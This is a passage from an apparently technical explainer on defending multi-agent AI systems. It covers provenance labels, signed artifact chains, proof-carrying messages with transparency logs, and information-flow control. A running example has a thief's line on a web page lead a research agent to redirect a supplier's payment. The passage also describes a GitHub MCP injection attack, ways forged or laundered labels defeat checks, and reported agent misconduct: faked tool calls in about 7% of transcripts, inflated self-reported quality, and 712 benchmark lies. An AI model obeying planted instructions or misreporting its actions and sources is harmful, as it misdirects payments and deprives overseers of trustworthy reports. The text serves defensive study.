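Morrison also suggests that a receiver could use the labels to count the different classes of source that support a claim, and act only if there are enough. Two are enough when the action affects only the receiver's own records. An action that affects the outside world, such as a payment, requires three, and the receiver must check each of them itself.

The Northfield message involves both kinds of action. Updating the supplier's bank details changes only the payments agent's own records, so it needs only two labels, and the receiver doesn't have to check them. Paying invoice 81 requires three checked labels. But once the false account is in the records, a later payment to Northfield could go to the thief even if someone has verified the invoice.

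Different classes may also lead back to the same source. Suppose the company saves a copy of its suppliers' web pages in a code repository every night. The thief's line would then appear in the repository's history, in a text search and in the saved file, so checks from three different classes would succeed. Morrison warns that someone who controls all the sources can defeat the count, and leaves it to receivers to choose independent sources.

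The document is an individual Internet-Draft that the IETF has not adopted. The current version is dated 9 August 2026 and expires on 10 February 2027. It leaves the exact encoding to developers, so two products could follow it and be unable to read each other's labels.

### JACS and the chain of custody

JACS, an open-source signing library for agents, links one signed piece of work to the next. Its A2A module wraps an artifact, the output of a task, in a signature and a hash. The JACS documentation describes this as cryptographic provenance for A2A, with support for signatures designed to withstand quantum computers.

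JACS's *Exchange Signed Artifacts* shows how a chain of signed artifacts works. Agent A signs an artifact whose data is "raw". Agent B signs a second artifact whose data is "processed" and names the first as its parent. A receiver that verifies the second artifact learns whether each agent's signature is valid. The library can also assemble the steps into a chain-of-custody document that lists their order, signers and times.

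For the Northfield message, a separate agent that fetches web pages could sign the page as it found it. The research agent would then sign its own message and name the signed page as the parent artifact. Because the original text would be in its own envelope, a paraphrase in the message would not break the page's signature. This is an advantage over a manifest that is lost when the text is reworded.

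The chain proves who signed each artifact. The parent link is the second signer's statement that one artifact builds on the other, and verification does not compare their contents. Agent B could replace "processed" with "bananas", sign the result, and the chain would still be valid. The link shows that B's software had the parent when it signed, but not that the model read the parent or relied on it.

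The chain also starts with the first party that uses JACS. Here that would be the fetching agent, since Northfield signed nothing. A thief who had edited the page would not appear in the chain.

JACS is available now as an optional A2A extension, which agents advertise in their Agent Cards. The documentation for release 0.6.1 targets A2A version 0.4.0, from September 2025, which A2A 1.0 has since replaced. By release 0.10.1, JACS had added signatures inside Markdown and plain text files, images, and emails.

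### When the writer of the text also writes the label

| Format | What it attaches to | Who writes it | After a paraphrase | What it asserts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV | Anything with an identifier | Anyone | Someone adds a new derivation statement | Exposure, influence or copying, depending on the statement | W3C standard since 2013 |
| C2PA | A file or a piece of text | The software that makes or edits it | The old manifest is lost; a new one can list the source as an ingredient | Mainly exposure, for `inputTo` ingredients | Published standard |
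| SEP-1913 | A tool's result, an item in it, or a request | The server first, then the agent's software | The labels carry over to the next request | Exposure | Draft |
| Morrison's draft | One assertion | The system that produced the text | The rewriting agent writes new labels | Warrant | Individual draft, expires February 2027 |
| JACS | A whole artifact or message | Each signing agent | The new artifact names the old one as its parent | Derivation, on the signer's word | Released software |

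In every row, whoever rewrites the text also labels the new version. When the research agent turns Northfield's notice into an instruction, the payments agent depends on the research agent to name the source page. This carries the same risks as the signed list of sources described earlier.

MCP's developers faced this problem when they designed the first tool annotations. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable", according to Model Context Protocol's March 2026 account. Basil Hosmer, who proposed the annotations, argued that clients should ignore everything an untrusted server puts in them, including the title. Under the resulting compromise, every annotation is a hint that clients must distrust by default, and each client decides how much weight to give hints from a server it knows.

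SEP-1913 does not change this. As gyorgy points out, a server that gives false information about its tools can just as easily do the same about its data. The new fields let honest servers provide more information, but they don't help detect dishonest servers.

Morrison warns that his grammar "provides no cryptographic binding between the annotation and any observed substrate state", and that a receiver must not treat a label as evidence that any source supported the claim. His lower threshold is hard to reconcile with this warning, because it lets a receiver act on two labels it has not checked.

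The reliability of these fields depends on which part of the agent fills them in. A thief's text can cause the language model to write "source: user's request", but it cannot change the fixed rule by which ordinary code merges flags. SEP-1913's propagation rules are simple enough for such code, whereas a label that depends on judging whether a source supports a claim will usually need a model. A receiver in the same company can find out whether the model or the code wrote the label, but a receiver elsewhere sees the same fields either way and cannot tell unless a party other than the agent also keeps a record.

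#### What an untrusted label is good for

The maintainers reply that labels can be useful without being proof. A company that runs both the research agent and the payments agent knows how each one fills in its fields, so it can base rules on those fields. It can treat the same fields from a stranger's agent only as information. According to Model Context Protocol, most clients trust whatever server the user has installed and make no finer distinction.

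Labels can also feed a policy engine, a program that applies fixed rules before an agent acts. For example, the engine might block open-world tools in any session that has touched private data. It can also combine the labels with other facts, so that one false label does not have to determine the outcome. For the Northfield message, it could compare the account number with the one in the old files and require a phone call if they differ, regardless of what the attribution field contains.

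Even when the payments agent doesn't know the sender, it has more reason to believe a label that admits the sender read the open web than one that denies it, because a thief gains little from the admission but wants the lighter scrutiny that a denial invites. The payments agent can therefore use labels to tighten its checks but never to relax them, and treat a missing label as the worst case, as MCP does for tools. This protects it from agents that leave the field empty, but requires extra telephone calls. An agent that falsely denied having read the page would gain nothing by it, but the payments agent still wouldn't know to check that page.

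The maintainers have also published questions for judging any new annotation. One of these, whether the annotation is a hint or a contract, raises a problem for `attribution`. A hint stays useful even if some servers get it wrong, while a contract has value only if it is true, and the maintainers want the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime to enforce contracts. A display title is clearly a hint. A list of sources is a hint if the payments agent uses it to decide whom to telephone, but a contract if the agent uses it to decide whether to skip the call.

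## Can independent records back up what an agent says about its sources?

A company can have a separate service record what its agents do, so that a receiver does not have to rely on the agents' own accounts, which are sometimes false. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) reports that an independent review found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

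Relying on what agents say about themselves can be worse than ignoring it. In *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, Prakash (2026) simulated ten agents competing for tasks, with three of the agents exaggerating their own quality. Always choosing the agent with the highest claimed score gave an average quality of 0.55 out of 1, compared with 0.68 for choosing at random and 0.95 for choosing by verified scores. The result depends on how many agents exaggerate and by how much. Trusting the claims did worse than choosing at random in 10 of 36 versions of the simulation.

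Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), gives the receiver evidence from the attesting signer described earlier. The sending agent could not have written this evidence because the signer runs outside the agent's control.

### From tool call to evidence

Suppose the company requires a person to approve any change to a supplier's bank details, and Alice in accounts approves one. PCM would turn her approval into evidence as follows.

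1. Before the research agent uses a tool, it submits the call to the attesting signer. The signer applies the company's policy, which may allow the call, flag it, deny it or require a person's answer. In this case the signer asks Alice.
2. For calls that matter, a separate program called an executor runs the tool and reports the result directly to the signer. The agent can also run a tool itself and report the result, but the signer marks that record as the agent's own report.
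3. The signer adds a record of each step to a log that the agent cannot write to.
4. The research agent writes its message to the payments agent, with the claim that Alice approved the change and the records that support it. The signer adds the time and a nonce and signs the whole message. It signs only in the name of the agent that asked, and no agent ever holds the key.
5. The payments agent checks the signature, the records and the claim. It needs the signer's public key, which it must already trust, but does not have to contact anyone.

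The log stores a keyed digest of each call's arguments instead of the arguments. The research agent can reveal the arguments of one call to support a claim while keeping the others private, which suits companies that don't want to expose their agents' work. A message with one claim is typically 4 to 6 kilobytes, and the receiver can verify it in about a millisecond.

### A Merkle proof with four records

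*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies a public log for the certificates that identify websites. The log is a Merkle tree, in which software combines hashes in pairs until one is left, as in the quotation scheme described earlier.

Suppose the log contains four records: the signer's decision to ask a person (record 0), the question to Alice (record 1), her approval (record 2) and the result of the call (record 3). The signer hashes each record to get h0, h1, h2 and h3, then combines them:

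```text
left  = hash(h0, h1)
right = hash(h2, h3)
root  = hash(left, right)
```

The signer then signs a checkpoint, which contains the number of records and the root. To prove that Alice's approval is in the log, the research agent sends record 2, the hashes h3 and `left`, and the checkpoint. The payments agent hashes record 2 to get h2, combines h2 with h3 to get `right`, and combines `left` with `right` to get the root. If this matches the root in the checkpoint, the record is in the log. If the research agent had changed a single character of Alice's answer, the roots would differ.

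An inclusion proof, which shows that a log contains a record, needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ hashes if the log has *n* records, so two are enough for four records and 20 for a million. Before hashing, the signer prefixes records with one byte and combined hashes with another, so nobody can pass off a combined hash as a record.

A dishonest signer could show different logs to different receivers. To detect this, a receiver can require signatures from witnesses, outside parties that countersign a checkpoint only if it is consistent with every earlier checkpoint they have seen. Witnesses are optional in PCM.

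The internet standard SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) uses similar logs for signed statements about products. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues describe it in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. A transparency service checks a statement against its policy, adds it to the log and returns a receipt proving that the statement is there. PCM adds rules for deciding whether a record supports a particular claim.

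### Proven, unproven or failed

PCM has four types of claim: that a test command passed, that the agent reached a certain internet host, that it wrote a file with certain contents, and that a named person approved a call.

A claim is proven if a record written by someone other than the agent shows exactly what the claim states. It is unproven if there is no evidence, or if the evidence shows less than the claim, such as an attempt to connect when the agent claims it connected. It fails if it is malformed, or if the records don't verify or don't show what the agent claims. An honest agent without evidence can therefore still send its message, and the receiver can treat the unproven part as the sender's word.

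An agent's own report is never enough to prove a claim. The receiver checks who reported each result by reading a field that only the signer can fill. If the research agent labels its own report as the executor's, the label has no effect.

Agents choose the names of their own calls, which can make approvals misleading. The research agent could give the name "northfield-account-change" to a harmless request to read a file, get Alice to approve it, and then claim that she had approved "northfield-account-change". PCM therefore requires three linked records: what the agent asked to do, the question the signer put to Alice, and her answer. The payments agent can also require that the approval cover the request in the message. For a direct approval, the tool and its arguments must match exactly, so approval for account 4416 would not support a request for account 4417.

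### Grants that can only narrow

Alice may not want to approve every payment individually. She can instead approve a grant, which lets an agent make one kind of request within certain limits until a certain time. If the grant allows it, the agent can delegate part of this authority to another agent. The first line below is a grant from Alice, and the others are attempts to delegate it:

```text
Alice's grant   supplier = Northfield   amount ≤ $5,000   until 11:00
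Attempt 1       supplier = Northfield   amount ≤ $2,000   until 10:30   allowed
Attempt 2       supplier = Northfield   amount ≤ $8,000   until 10:30   refused
Attempt 3                               amount ≤ $2,000   until 10:30   refused
```

The third attempt fails because it leaves out the supplier, even though it lowers the amount. For every condition in the original grant, the new grant must have a condition on the same field that is at least as strict. If Sat(*C*) is the set of requests that satisfy the conditions *C*, then after *n* delegations

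```text
Sat(Cₙ) ⊆ … ⊆ Sat(C₁) ⊆ Sat(C₀)
```

where *C₀* contains the conditions that Alice approved. The signer checks this before signing a new grant, and the receiver checks the whole chain again. The second check protects the receiver if the signer has a bug. When Ghosh had 11 invalid grants signed with the real key to imitate one, the receiver rejected all of them.

The first grant in a chain must come from a named person other than the agent's operator or the grant's recipient. It can last at most 24 hours because PCM cannot revoke grants.

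### The benchmark

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages based on real activity: tests ran, programs fetched web pages and wrote files, and test identities answered approval requests. Of these messages, 712 were lies of 16 kinds, including invented events, failures reported as successes, altered records, repeated messages and widened grants. The rest were mostly honest messages, some without their evidence, and true claims written in unusual ways.

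| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, out of 712 | What it mainly catches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | 712 | Nothing |
| A2A with signed Agent Cards | 712 | Nothing |
| uAgents, a format that signs each message | 702 | Messages meant for another receiver |
| RFC 9421 signatures with replay checks | 682 | 30 of the 50 replays |
| The PCM signature alone | 643 | Forged or missing signatures and unreadable messages |
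| SCITT receipts | 550 | Altered records and records that are not in the log |
| Verifiable Intent, Mastercard's mandate system | 509 | False approvals and grants |
| AP2 mandates | 504 | False approvals and grants |
| AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 together | 365 | The lies that at least one of them catches |
| All of PCM | 10 | Everything except out-of-date evidence |

Before running the benchmark, Ghosh set four hypotheses, two of which failed. The first was that PCM would accept no lies. It accepted 10, all based on events that had happened but no longer described the current state. In five, the agent cited a passing test run, although the code had since changed and the tests had then failed. In the other five, the agent cited the first version of a file it had since overwritten.

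The second failed hypothesis was that PCM would prove at least 99% of honest claims with independent evidence. It proved 76 of 78, or 97.4%. In the two misses, the agent had reached a website that returned "page not found", and the executor recorded the reply as a failure. Two hypotheses held. All 72 claims based only on an agent's own report stayed unproven, and two separately written verifiers always agreed.

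PCM's strictness also affects honest agents that spell addresses, file paths or numbers in unusual ways. Of 35 true messages with such spellings, PCM accepted 5, marked 12 as partly unproven and rejected 18.

The comparison favours PCM in several ways. Ghosh built both the protocol and the benchmark, and chose the kinds of lies. He modelled the six rival systems from their specifications, after seeing PCM's results, instead of running their software. AP2's mandates concern purchases, so they could not catch any of the 450 lies about tests, hosts and files. But AP2's score is better than it should be, because its model rejected some lies only for lack of data. Ghosh's best estimate of its true score is 553.

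He also used the benchmark to improve PCM. In the first full run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies (3.3%), including requests for $50 refunds backed by approval for $5. He fixed these problems, added 47 messages and ran the test again, and PCM accepted 10 of 712 lies (1.4%). The first figure is probably a better guide to how PCM would do against lies its designer had not anticipated.

The result still supports the main idea. The three rival systems together accepted half of the lies because none of them has a rule for deciding whether an independent record supports a claim. A sender can cite a real record for a claim the record does not support, and every signature will be valid.

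### Decision receipts and protected gateways

A simpler kind of evidence records only what a policy decided. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, defines a receipt that a program between the agent and its tools signs each time it allows or denies a call. For the fetch of Northfield's page, it could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "protectmcp:decision",
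  "tool_name": "fetch_page",
  "decision": "allow",
  "policy_digest": "sha256:a8f3...c91e",
  "issued_at": "2026-12-04T09:28:00Z",
  "issuer_id": "sb:issuer:4Kpm7Q3wXx2b"
}
```

(The real receipt puts these fields in an envelope with the signature.) The payments agent could learn that a policy allowed the research agent to fetch a page at 09:28, but not which page. Farley leaves out prompts and the full contents of requests to protect privacy. The issuer can add a digest of the tool's input or output so that anyone with a copy of the page can check that it matches. The receipt has no field for what the agent later wrote. The draft dates from April 2026, and this version expired in October.

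Both PCM and decision receipts depend on the honesty of whoever runs the recording service. Anyone with the PCM signer's key could invent approvals, grants and log entries. This is a smaller risk for the payments agent, whose own company runs the signer, than for a supplier's agent, which would have to rely on another company's signer.

The cMCP project, described earlier, addresses this by running the policy check inside protected hardware. The hardware's attestation includes a digest of the policy, so an outsider can confirm that the approved rules were in force. If the policy banned changes to bank details in any session that had opened a web page, the payments agent could verify that the gateway had applied the ban. Siddique points out that the attestation does not show that the policy is good. By default, cMCP produces one signed record per session, though an operator can choose one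 per call. It was still a developer preview in July 2026.

Protected hardware does not make a tool's answer true. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and signs a receipt of each reply. If a malicious server falsely reports that it has done something, the program issues a false receipt with a valid signature. The same would happen in PCM if an executor made a false report.

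### What the records show about a paraphrase

None of the benchmark's 16 classes involves paraphrase, so how PCM would treat the Northfield message is a matter of inference from its rules.

The signature covers the whole message, but the receiver checks only the structured claims in it. For free text such as "Update Northfield's account to the one ending 4417", the receiver has only the sender's word. The research agent could add a claim that it had reached `northfield.example`, and an executor's record could prove it. That would show that a tool connected to Northfield's website, but not that the model read the page with the notice or that the account number came from there. The record would prove the same claim if the agent had only looked up delivery times.

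Ghosh allows new types of claim, but each must come with an exact test that gives every verifier the same answer. "The agent fetched a page with this digest" could meet that requirement, but no exact test exists for "This sentence came from that page." PCM will not even prove that an agent reached the internet address 0127.0.0.1, because some programs read it as 127.0.0.1 and others as 87.0.0.1. People and programs disagree far more often about what a paraphrase means.

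*Epistemic Guard* compares free text with receipts, using a small language model to find sentences in which an agent claims to have done something. In a test on 60 live exchanges, it caught 25 of 26 false claims but raised false alarms on 13 of 34 honest replies. Maxwell accepts the false alarms because they only make the agent rewrite its reply. The test covered claims about the agent's own actions, which are easier to check against receipts than claims about where an idea came from.

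Other systems link statements to sources, but their checks don't establish that a statement came from its source. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, sorts an agent's statements by how the agent could know them, such as from a tool's output, by inference or from an outside source. If the agent writes that interest rates will rise "according to Reuters", the software checks that it fetched a Reuters page. By the same test, "Northfield has changed banks, according to its website" would pass if the agent had fetched the page, whatever the page contained.

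*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) goes further and binds a statement to an exact passage, the document version and the run that produced the statement. Its receipts exposed 1,275 of 1,280 attempts to swap in a statement, passage or run from elsewhere. For the Northfield message, such a receipt could link the claim about account 4417 to the sentence in the notice. But a valid receipt does not show that the passage supports the statement. In a separate test, the basic word-matching check accepted all 16 claims that had been altered to share words with their passages without being supported by them. A better checker still accepted about 7% of unsupported claims on a separate set of examples. Even if a passage fully supports a statement, that shows the statement is warranted, not that the passage influenced it.

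Paraphrase also makes it harder to count independent sources. Suppose a thief posts the false account number on three websites. The log would correctly show that the research agent visited all three. *Epistemic Guard* tries to recognise copies by comparing short runs of words, so that copies of one story count as a single source. It grouped every set of copies correctly when about 15% of the wording had changed, but only 40% of the sets when about 30% had changed. When the changes reached about 45% and included rearranged clauses, it grouped none. Three heavily reworded copies of the thief's notice would therefore count as three independent sources.

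#### Records the sender leaves out

The research agent still chooses which PCM records to attach, and could leave out the thief's email. Ghosh has designed an extension, mainly to catch out-of-date evidence, that would also limit this choice. The signer would include in each message a reference to the agent's latest record. Each record already contains the hash of the one before it, so the agent could be required to attach every record from a given event onwards, and any gap would be visible.

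If the receiver required the full sequence from the start of the agent's session, it could see every tool call that had passed through the signer. This use of the extension goes beyond Ghosh's proposal. The sequence would reveal the thief's email if the agent had fetched it with a tool during that session, but not if the text had come from the user, an earlier session or a tool that bypassed the signer. It would also make messages larger and show the receiver much of the agent's other work. At Ghosh's estimate of about a kilobyte per record, a session with 400 records would add about 400 kilobytes to a message.

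Kainan and Hershman propose keeping a complete log of each session, including prompts, the model's reasoning and tool results, and linking it to the work the session produced. In their example, an auditor could trace a change in a company's software back to every session that affected it. An auditor could use a log like this to see nearly everything the research agent had read. But they warn that a valid signature on such evidence does not show that the evidence includes every relevant fact or that its claims are true. They describe the design but report no results from using it.

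### Asking who approved the change

The payments agent may not need to know where the change originated. It can refuse to update bank details unless an authorised person has approved the exact change, and PCM lets it check for that approval. In the original Northfield case nobody approved the change, so the message would fail this check whether the change came from the page, an email or the model itself.

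The payments agent has to be set up to require the approval. By default, PCM accepts a message that lacks a required approval but marks it as having something unproven, and the receiver should then treat it as the sender's unverified claim. In strict mode, the receiver rejects the message.

Under an approval rule, a user who has confirmed a new bank account by telephone can approve the change, and the payments agent can then make it. The ban discussed earlier would block that change if an agent had already opened a web page.

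In the benchmark, PCM accepted none of the 90 lies that Ghosh classed as being about authority, while the AP2 model accepted 21. Authority suits this kind of evidence because a person gives approval by answering a specific question at a specific time, and the signer can record the exact terms.

A broad approval weakens this protection. If Alice gives the research agent permission to change any supplier's account for the next hour, the approval covers the thief's instruction and the payments agent will accept it. An approval can also be used more than once. The nonce stops the payments agent from accepting the same message twice, but the research agent could write a new message with the same arguments and cite the same approval. To prevent this, the company needs to include something unique in each request, such as a request number.

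Like a user who signs a payment mandate, Alice can be deceived. If the approval screen shows her only the research agent's message, she has no more information than the payments agent had. If it also shows the old account number and the record of the visit to Northfield's website, she has a reason to call the supplier before she answers.

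## Can the software around a model label derived text with its sources?

PCM can prove that the research agent connected to Northfield's website, but it has no exact test for whether a sentence came from a page there. Information-flow control doesn't need such a test. The software around the model labels everything the agent reads, then gives whatever the model writes the combined labels of everything in its context, regardless of what the words mean.

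### Labels and joins

A label can record how far the company trusts a text, who may read it, or who could have written it. Labels have an order, from less restrictive to more restrictive. The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. How to work it out depends on the kind of label:

| Kind of label | First input | Second input | Join |
|---|---|---|---|
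| Integrity | The user's request: trusted | Northfield's page: untrusted | Untrusted |
| Permitted readers | Priya's email: Alex, Priya | Marco's email: Alex, Marco | Alex |
| Possible writers | The user's request: the user | Northfield's page: Northfield | The user, Northfield |

The second row is an example from Microsoft. Priya has emailed Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who is not allowed to see the figures yet, has emailed Alex about them. Once Alex's agent has read both emails, anything it writes is for Alex alone, so the software stops it from replying to Marco without approval. The third row comes closest to naming a content origin. Its list of writers only grows, like the list of sources in SEP-1913.

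### How FIDES tracks labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that applies these rules to an agent's planner, the code that decides after each message whether to query the model, call a tool or finish. In its simplest form, the planner would handle the Northfield case as follows.

1. The user's request enters the context with the label "trusted".
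2. The model asks to fetch Northfield's page. This request inherits the context's label, so it is trusted and the software carries it out.
3. The page arrives with the label "untrusted". The planner adds it to the context and joins the labels, which makes the whole context untrusted.
4. The model writes "Update Northfield's account to the one ending 4417 before paying invoice 81". The planner gives this output the context's label, untrusted.
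5. Before sending the instruction to the payments agent, the software checks its policy. Consequential actions require a trusted label, so it refuses.

In general, if the context contains messages with labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the label of the output is

```text
ℓ(output) = ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ
```

The formula does not depend on the output's wording, so the label survives any paraphrase, as SEP-1913's labels do. The planner also labels the choice of tool, which covers cases where a page changes what the agent does without leaving any words in the message. The method is sound in that an output is always labeled untrusted if an untrusted text in the context contributed to it. An output can also be labeled untrusted when that text contributed nothing, because the label records only that the text was in the context.

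The guarantee assumes that the labels on the inputs are correct and that the tools and the planner's own code work properly. It also doesn't cover what someone could infer from the agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent reads a confidential contract and decides from its contents whether to visit a public website. The website's owner could learn something from the visit even if the agent sends no text. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean blocking almost every outside action once an agent had read anything confidential.

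#### Keeping untrusted text out of the context

The simple planner becomes untrusted as soon as it reads one untrusted page. The full version of FIDES avoids this by storing the page in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. A second, quarantined model that cannot call tools reads the page and writes a summary into another variable. The first model can send that summary to the user without reading it. In the Northfield case, the user would get the summary, but the model that chooses the agent's actions would never see the notice.

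Sometimes the planner needs information from a text before it can choose its next step. The quarantined model can supply it in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer is still labeled untrusted, but the label also records that the answer carries only one bit. A policy may allow the planner to use it because one bit cannot contain an attacker's instructions.

#### The evaluation

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacks in four simulated settings. They paired each task with every attack in the same setting and averaged the results over five runs. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, no attacks succeeded against either system.

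The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. Costa and colleagues gave an untrusted label to every field that at least one attack in the benchmark used, so the test shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not whether a company would label its own data correctly. They also did not count attacks that only changed the text an agent wrote, such as by putting a false account number in the user's summary, without affecting the agent's actions or leaking anything.

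The checks also stopped many legitimate tasks. These are the completion rates with no attack, using OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Planner | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With checks, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner on average, and 16 points more with o1, a stronger model. Both models date from 2024, and a newer one would probably make better use of the variables. But some failures were intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and reading the file makes the context untrusted, which blocks the payment. The payment would be blocked with a stronger model too, because the label would be the same.

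### Twenty-one sources for one fact

Suppose a user asks an agent how quickly Northfield delivers. The agent runs a search that returns twenty pages, finds the answer on page 7 and ignores the rest. If each label is a set of sources, the join is the union of all the sets:

```text
{request} ∪ {page 1} ∪ … ∪ {page 20} = 21 sources
```

Only the request and page 7 contributed to the answer, so 19 of the 21 entries don't help a receiver decide which source to check. If the agent sends its answer to a second agent that has read twenty other pages, the label on the second agent's next message will list at least 41 sources.

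Integrity labels deteriorate similarly. If each page the agents read has an independent 95% chance of being one the company trusts, the chance that all twenty are trusted is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The answer would be labeled untrusted the other 64% of the time, even though page 7 is trusted 95% of the time. Security researchers call this label creep.

Labels that outlast a single task make the problem worse. The system in *ActPlane* (2026) labels files and running programs and never removes a label, so that no history is lost. Every later program that reads a file therefore inherits all of the file's labels. Microsoft's toolkit for building agents has included FIDES as an experimental feature since May 2026. With FIDES, once untrusted text enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the text, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection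 from hijacking your agent* (2026).

Asking a person can limit label creep. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built on FIDES to make an agent that has access to the policies and can ask the user to endorse a text before the agent reads it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. On AgentDojo, this agent completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals. But endorsement changes the label from untrusted to trusted, so a user who endorsed Northfield's page without noticing the thief's line would make that line trusted too.

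*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing yes-or-no labels with graded ones that estimate how much information an output carries about each input. An answer could then be labeled as drawing mostly on page 7 and only slightly on the other pages. This would require estimating each input's influence on the output, which the simple join avoids.

### Writing the answer again from fewer sources

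Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose a way to narrow the label without asking anyone. For the delivery question, it works like this:

1. The model answers from the request and all twenty pages.
2. The software removes pages and measures how likely the model would be to give the same answer from what remains. It looks for the least restrictive label that still makes the answer likely enough.
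3. It finds that the request and page 7 are enough, and runs the model again with only these two texts.
4. It discards the first answer and returns the second, with the label {request, page 7}.

The measure in step 2 is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the average probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to each word or word fragment of the answer. The software accepts a smaller context if

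```text
perplexity(smaller context) − perplexity(full context) ≤ λ
```

where λ is a tolerance that the developer sets. Suppose the average probability is 0.8 with all the pages and 0.7 with only page 7. The perplexities are 1.25 and 1.43, a difference of 0.18. With λ at 0.2, the value that Siddiqui and colleagues used for agents, the software accepts the smaller context. If the average probability fell to 0.1 without page 7, the perplexity would be 10 and the software would keep the page.

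The third step makes the narrower label safe even if a model's estimate of which pages mattered is wrong or a thief has manipulated it. The model writes the second answer without the other pages in its context, so it cannot repeat or paraphrase them. The label still records exposure, but to fewer texts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of agent defences, describes this method as giving up soundness for usefulness. That would be true of a system that kept the first answer and only deleted labels from it, but Siddiqui and colleagues' system replaces the first answer with the second.

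The method replaces the original answer with a new one that may be worse, and the extra runs take more time and money. If the only labels are "trusted" and "untrusted", the method has one smaller context to test, but if each of the 21 sources has its own label, there are 2²¹, or about two million, possible combinations. The search can skip most of them by assuming that adding documents never makes the answer less likely. This assumption is not always true, so the search may miss a narrower label, though the label it returns is still safe.

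The example also depends on the agent having found all twenty pages in one search. In FIDES, a tool's result inherits the label of the request that produced it, because an earlier page may have led the agent to the next one. If the agent had opened the pages one at a time, page 7 would carry the labels of pages 1 to 6, and the software could remove only pages 8 to 20. The narrowest label that included page 7 would have eight sources instead of two.

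Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method with Llama 2, a model family from 2023. In 20 short agent conversations where a better label was possible, the smaller model found a better label in 17 of them and the larger model in 19. Each conversation had only two retrieved documents, which is much easier than handling twenty pages. On questions about news articles, the smaller model assigned the correct label in about 57% of cases where an improvement was possible. In a harder search, with 14 documents and 16,384 possible labels, the method found exactly the right set of labels for 86% of the questions.

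The method would correctly keep the untrusted label on the Northfield message, because if the software removed the page, the model would have no reason to write about account 4417. A thief can add distracting text to untrusted pages so that the method fails to find a better label. This blocks useful work but does not make an unsafe action look safe.

The risk is greater when a trusted source repeats an untrusted one. Siddiqui and colleagues present this as a feature because it lets an IT administrator endorse advice from an unknown website by confirming it. But if an employee pastes Northfield's notice into a trusted internal document without checking it, the software can regenerate the instruction from that document and label it trusted. The account number would then be treated as trusted without any new evidence, as in the laundering that Romanchuk and Bondar describe.

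### Labels in gateways and between agents

A company can track labels without changing each agent by using a gateway, a program that all of its agents' tool calls pass through. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, an MCP gateway that labels tools instead of data. A developer or administrator labels each tool with the confidentiality, high or low, of the sources it reads from and writes to. The gateway keeps one label for the session and updates it after every call.

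Ntousakis applied SAMOS to a known attack on GitHub's MCP server. The attacker posts an issue in a public code repository, with instructions to copy information from the owner's private repositories into a public file. SAMOS marks the session as public when the agent reads the issue, then blocks the call when the agent tries to open a private repository.

This case is the only result, and it doesn't show how often the rule stops attacks or blocks legitimate work. The rule could block quite a lot of legitimate work, since a developer may want an agent to read a public issue and then look at private code. Labels on tools are also imprecise. GitHub's file-reading tool opens both public and private files, so its developers would have to split it in two or make it return a label with each file. SAMOS tracks confidentiality but not integrity, so it would not record that the instruction in the Northfield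 message came from an untrusted page. Ntousakis leaves systems with several agents to future work.

Microsoft has released a gateway that can give different labels to public and private items returned by the same tool. For each tool, a developer describes the format of the results, writes a function that computes their labels from the input labels, and chooses a policy. This takes more work than marking each tool "high" or "low".

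GitHub avoids label creep by removing untrusted items before the model reads them. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes five integrity levels, from "merged", for material that a maintainer has accepted into the project, down to "blocked". If the minimum is "approved", the gateway removes a stranger's comment and records the removal, unless a maintainer has endorsed the comment, for example with a thumbs-up. This suits a project that can do without strangers' comments, but the research agent could not summarise Northfield's terms without reading Northfield's page.

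The label has to travel with each message between agents. In *SafeFlow* (2026), the software copies labels whenever one agent sends text to another or retrieves stored text. A model can supply evidence about a label but cannot remove it. A blocked action can go ahead only if a fixed rule confirms that the task needs it and that its target is authorised.

*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes that the receiving software check who sent a message, label the content with the verified sender, and carry that label into everything its own agent derives from it. On its own, this would label the Northfield instruction "research agent". To learn about the web page, the payments agent would also need the label that the research agent's software had computed.

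### Signing a label for another company

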